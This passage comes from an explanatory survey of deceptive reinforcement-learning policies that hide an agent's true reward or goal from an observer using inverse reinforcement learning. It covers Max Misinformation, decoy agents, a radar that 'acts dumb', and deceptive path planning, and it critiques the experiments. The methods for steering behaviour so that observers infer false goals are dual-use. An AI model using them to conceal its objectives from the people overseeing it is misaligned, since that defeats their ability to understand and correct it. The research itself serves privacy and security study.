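Chirra and colleagues test two kinds of anti-reward. The trajectory-based kind is $-\log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is a nearly optimal policy with a little randomness, so an action that $\pi^*$ rarely takes gets a high reward. For the occupancy-based kind, they search for a reward whose best policy differs from the original optimal policy in the states and actions it visits, according to a chosen measure of distance.

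Suppose the agent in the three-state example starts in state 2 and the anti-reward is 1 in state 1. The best possible return is 9, and the owner sets the floor at 4.5. The agent then goes left or right from state 2 with equal probability and stays at whichever end it reaches. Under IRL, the agent appears to like both ends equally. The solution must randomise in state 2, because a deterministic policy can reach only one end of the row. Chirra and colleagues nevertheless describe the policies as deterministic, because for a fixed multiplier $\lambda$ they are optimal for the single reward $\lambda r + r^-$.

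Deterministic policies also make the agent's next move easy to predict. Chirra and colleagues suggest computing several policies with different anti-rewards and choosing one at random for each episode. The mixture still meets the floor because every policy in it does. Adding randomness to each action takes less computation but can push the return below the floor.

The next table gives the Pearson correlation between the true reward and the one recovered by an observer who knows the exact occupancy frequencies. Lower values mean better protection. Four Rooms is a grid divided by walls, and in the cyber security task the agent switches between network configurations.

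| Environment | MEIR | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based | Max Misinformation, occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| FrozenLake, 5 × 5 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.25 to 0.46 |
| FrozenLake, 10 × 10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Four Rooms, 13 × 13 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Cyber security | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

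Chirra and colleagues write that their method consistently beats randomisation, but it did worse in the cyber security task. The MEIR column also shows a problem with the attack. The rewards in these tasks depend only on the state, and an observer who knows the random policy exactly can usually recover everything about such rewards except scale and a constant, which would give a correlation of 1. The attack reached only 0.41 on the larger Four Rooms grid, probably because the IRL software stopped short of the exact solution. A better attacker might therefore do better against Max Misinformation as well.

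### The comparison with functional noise

Chirra and colleagues also compared Max Misinformation with Wang and Hegde's functional noise, the differentially private method that adds random curves to the Q-function. Running times limited the test to the smaller grids.

| Environment | Functional noise | Max Misinformation, trajectory-based | Max Misinformation, occupancy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
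| Four Rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| FrozenLake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The trajectory-based version has slightly lower correlations than functional noise, and the occupancy-based version has clearly higher ones. On a 5 × 5 grid, the correlation between two unrelated rewards typically differs from zero by about 0.2, or about 0.09 when averaged over five seeds, so the differences of 0.06 in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Chirra and colleagues also report EPIC distances, but these add almost no information, because EPIC is a fixed function of the Pearson correlation when rewards depend only on the state.

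These results are hard to reconcile with Prakash and colleagues' claim, repeated by Chirra and colleagues, that private training does not reduce the quality of the recovered reward. Correlations of 0.09 and 0.11 mean that the observer learned almost nothing about the rewards under functional noise. If the claim is correct, the attack must do just as badly without noise, but Chirra and colleagues do not report a noise-free control.

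The low correlations could also mean that the private agents had hardly learned the task. The comparison does not include their returns or privacy budget. In a separate plot for Four Rooms, returns under functional noise vary widely between seeds, so some of these agents may have earned very little. Max Misinformation guarantees a minimum return, but the comparison does not include the minimum used, and the choice of settings seems to matter. In random MDPs, the trajectory-based version scored 0.30 here and 0.58 in the comparison with MEIR. A fair test would match the returns of the two methods and then compare the recovered rewards.

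### Decoys and small sacrifices

More recent work has tried to reduce the cost of deception. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, add a deception term with weight β to the planner's objective. It comes in three forms:

- *Diversionary deception* pushes the occupancy frequencies away from the optimal ones, so that the observer draws any wrong conclusion.
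- *Targeted deception* pulls them towards a pattern that suggests a particular false goal.
- *Equivocal deception* makes the agents visit real and decoy goals equally often.

Each form of deception has a limit on how much return the planner can lose. For diversionary deception, the planner maximises return plus β times the squared distance from the optimal frequencies $x^*$. Choosing $x^*$ would give the best return and a distance of zero. The planner's choice must score at least as high on this combined objective, so its loss in return cannot exceed β times its squared distance from $x^*$. The actual losses were much smaller than the limits.

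The test used five agents defending a network, one real and four decoys. The attacker used three IRL algorithms to try to find the real one. The table gives results for the algorithm that uses a neural network. Without deception, it found the real agent in at least 99 of 100 runs, compared with 20 expected from guessing.

| Deception | β | Share of best return kept | Runs in which the attacker chose the real agent |
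|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 98.04% | 0 |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 99.95% | 0 |
| Equivocal | 50 | 99.99% | 36 |

The team loses little return because of the decoys. Each decoy's rewards are 1% of the real agent's, so its strange behavior barely affects the total. If all four decoys earned nothing and the real agent behaved optimally, the team would still keep about 96% of its return. A single patrol that must visit the animals has no decoys to rely on. More deception was also not always better. In the diversionary test, raising β from 0.4 to 0.9 let the attacker find the real agent in 42 runs, about twice the rate of guessing.

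Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, hide a radar's strategy from the target it is tracking. The target, as the observer, uses revealed preference, a method from economics that tests whether some utility function could explain a series of choices. The test is a list of linear inequalities, much like Ng and Russell's condition. The radar chooses slightly worse responses so that its true utility only barely satisfies the inequalities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* describes the same approach as making a smart sensor "act dumb". The approach works against an observer who prefers explanations with a wide margin, as Ng and Russell's linear program does. The true utility is still in the feasible set, so an observer who keeps the whole set is not misled.

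### Observers who expect deception

Max Misinformation assumes that the observer takes the agent's behaviour at face value. Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers who know that the agent is misleading them. Both divide the places the agent visits into clusters and run IRL on one cluster, either a random one or the one where the agent spends the most time. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. This doesn't show that the defence is strong, because neither observer uses knowledge of how the owner computes the policy.

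In the three-state example, such knowledge is very useful. If the owner sets the floor at 40% of the best return, then from state 2 the agent goes to its real goal 40% of the time and to the false one 60% of the time. An ordinary observer concludes that the end the agent visits more often is better. An observer who knows the method, the floor, and that the reward is at one end of the row picks the other end, and is always right if they have the full policy. Only a floor of 50% makes the behaviour identical under both rewards, and then no observer can do better than guess. This floor matches the usefulness bound, since no policy can achieve more than half the best return under both rewards.

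He and colleagues give a formula for the leak that no useful agent can avoid. Let $S$ be the secret, $V$ everything the observer sees, and $C$ the part of $V$ that the task forces the agent to reveal. Then

$$I(S;V) = I(S;C) + I(S;V \mid C)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A defence can remove only the second term, and it must consider everything the observer can see, because an agent that hides its secret in one channel may reveal it in another.

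Kim and colleagues leave for future work the case of observers who expect deception, but game theory can model such observers. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) model an attacker with a secret destination and a defender who must decide where to place resources. They look for an equilibrium in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's and the defender's beliefs follow from the attacker's strategy. The attacker chooses at random between shortest and longer paths, and the defender takes this into account, so the deception does not depend on the defender being naive.

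An observer can also learn from experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that sees the full path and the true goal after each episode and retrains on them. Earlier deceptive planners quickly became predictable to this observer. Updating the agent after every episode helped only partly, because the agent always adapted one step behind the observer. The paper's method, Deceptive Meta Planning, instead trains a starting policy that can adapt quickly as the observer improves. In grid worlds it kept deceiving the observer with competitive path costs. However, after each episode the agent receives the probabilities that the observer assigned to each goal, which a real adversary, such as a poacher watching rangers, would not share.
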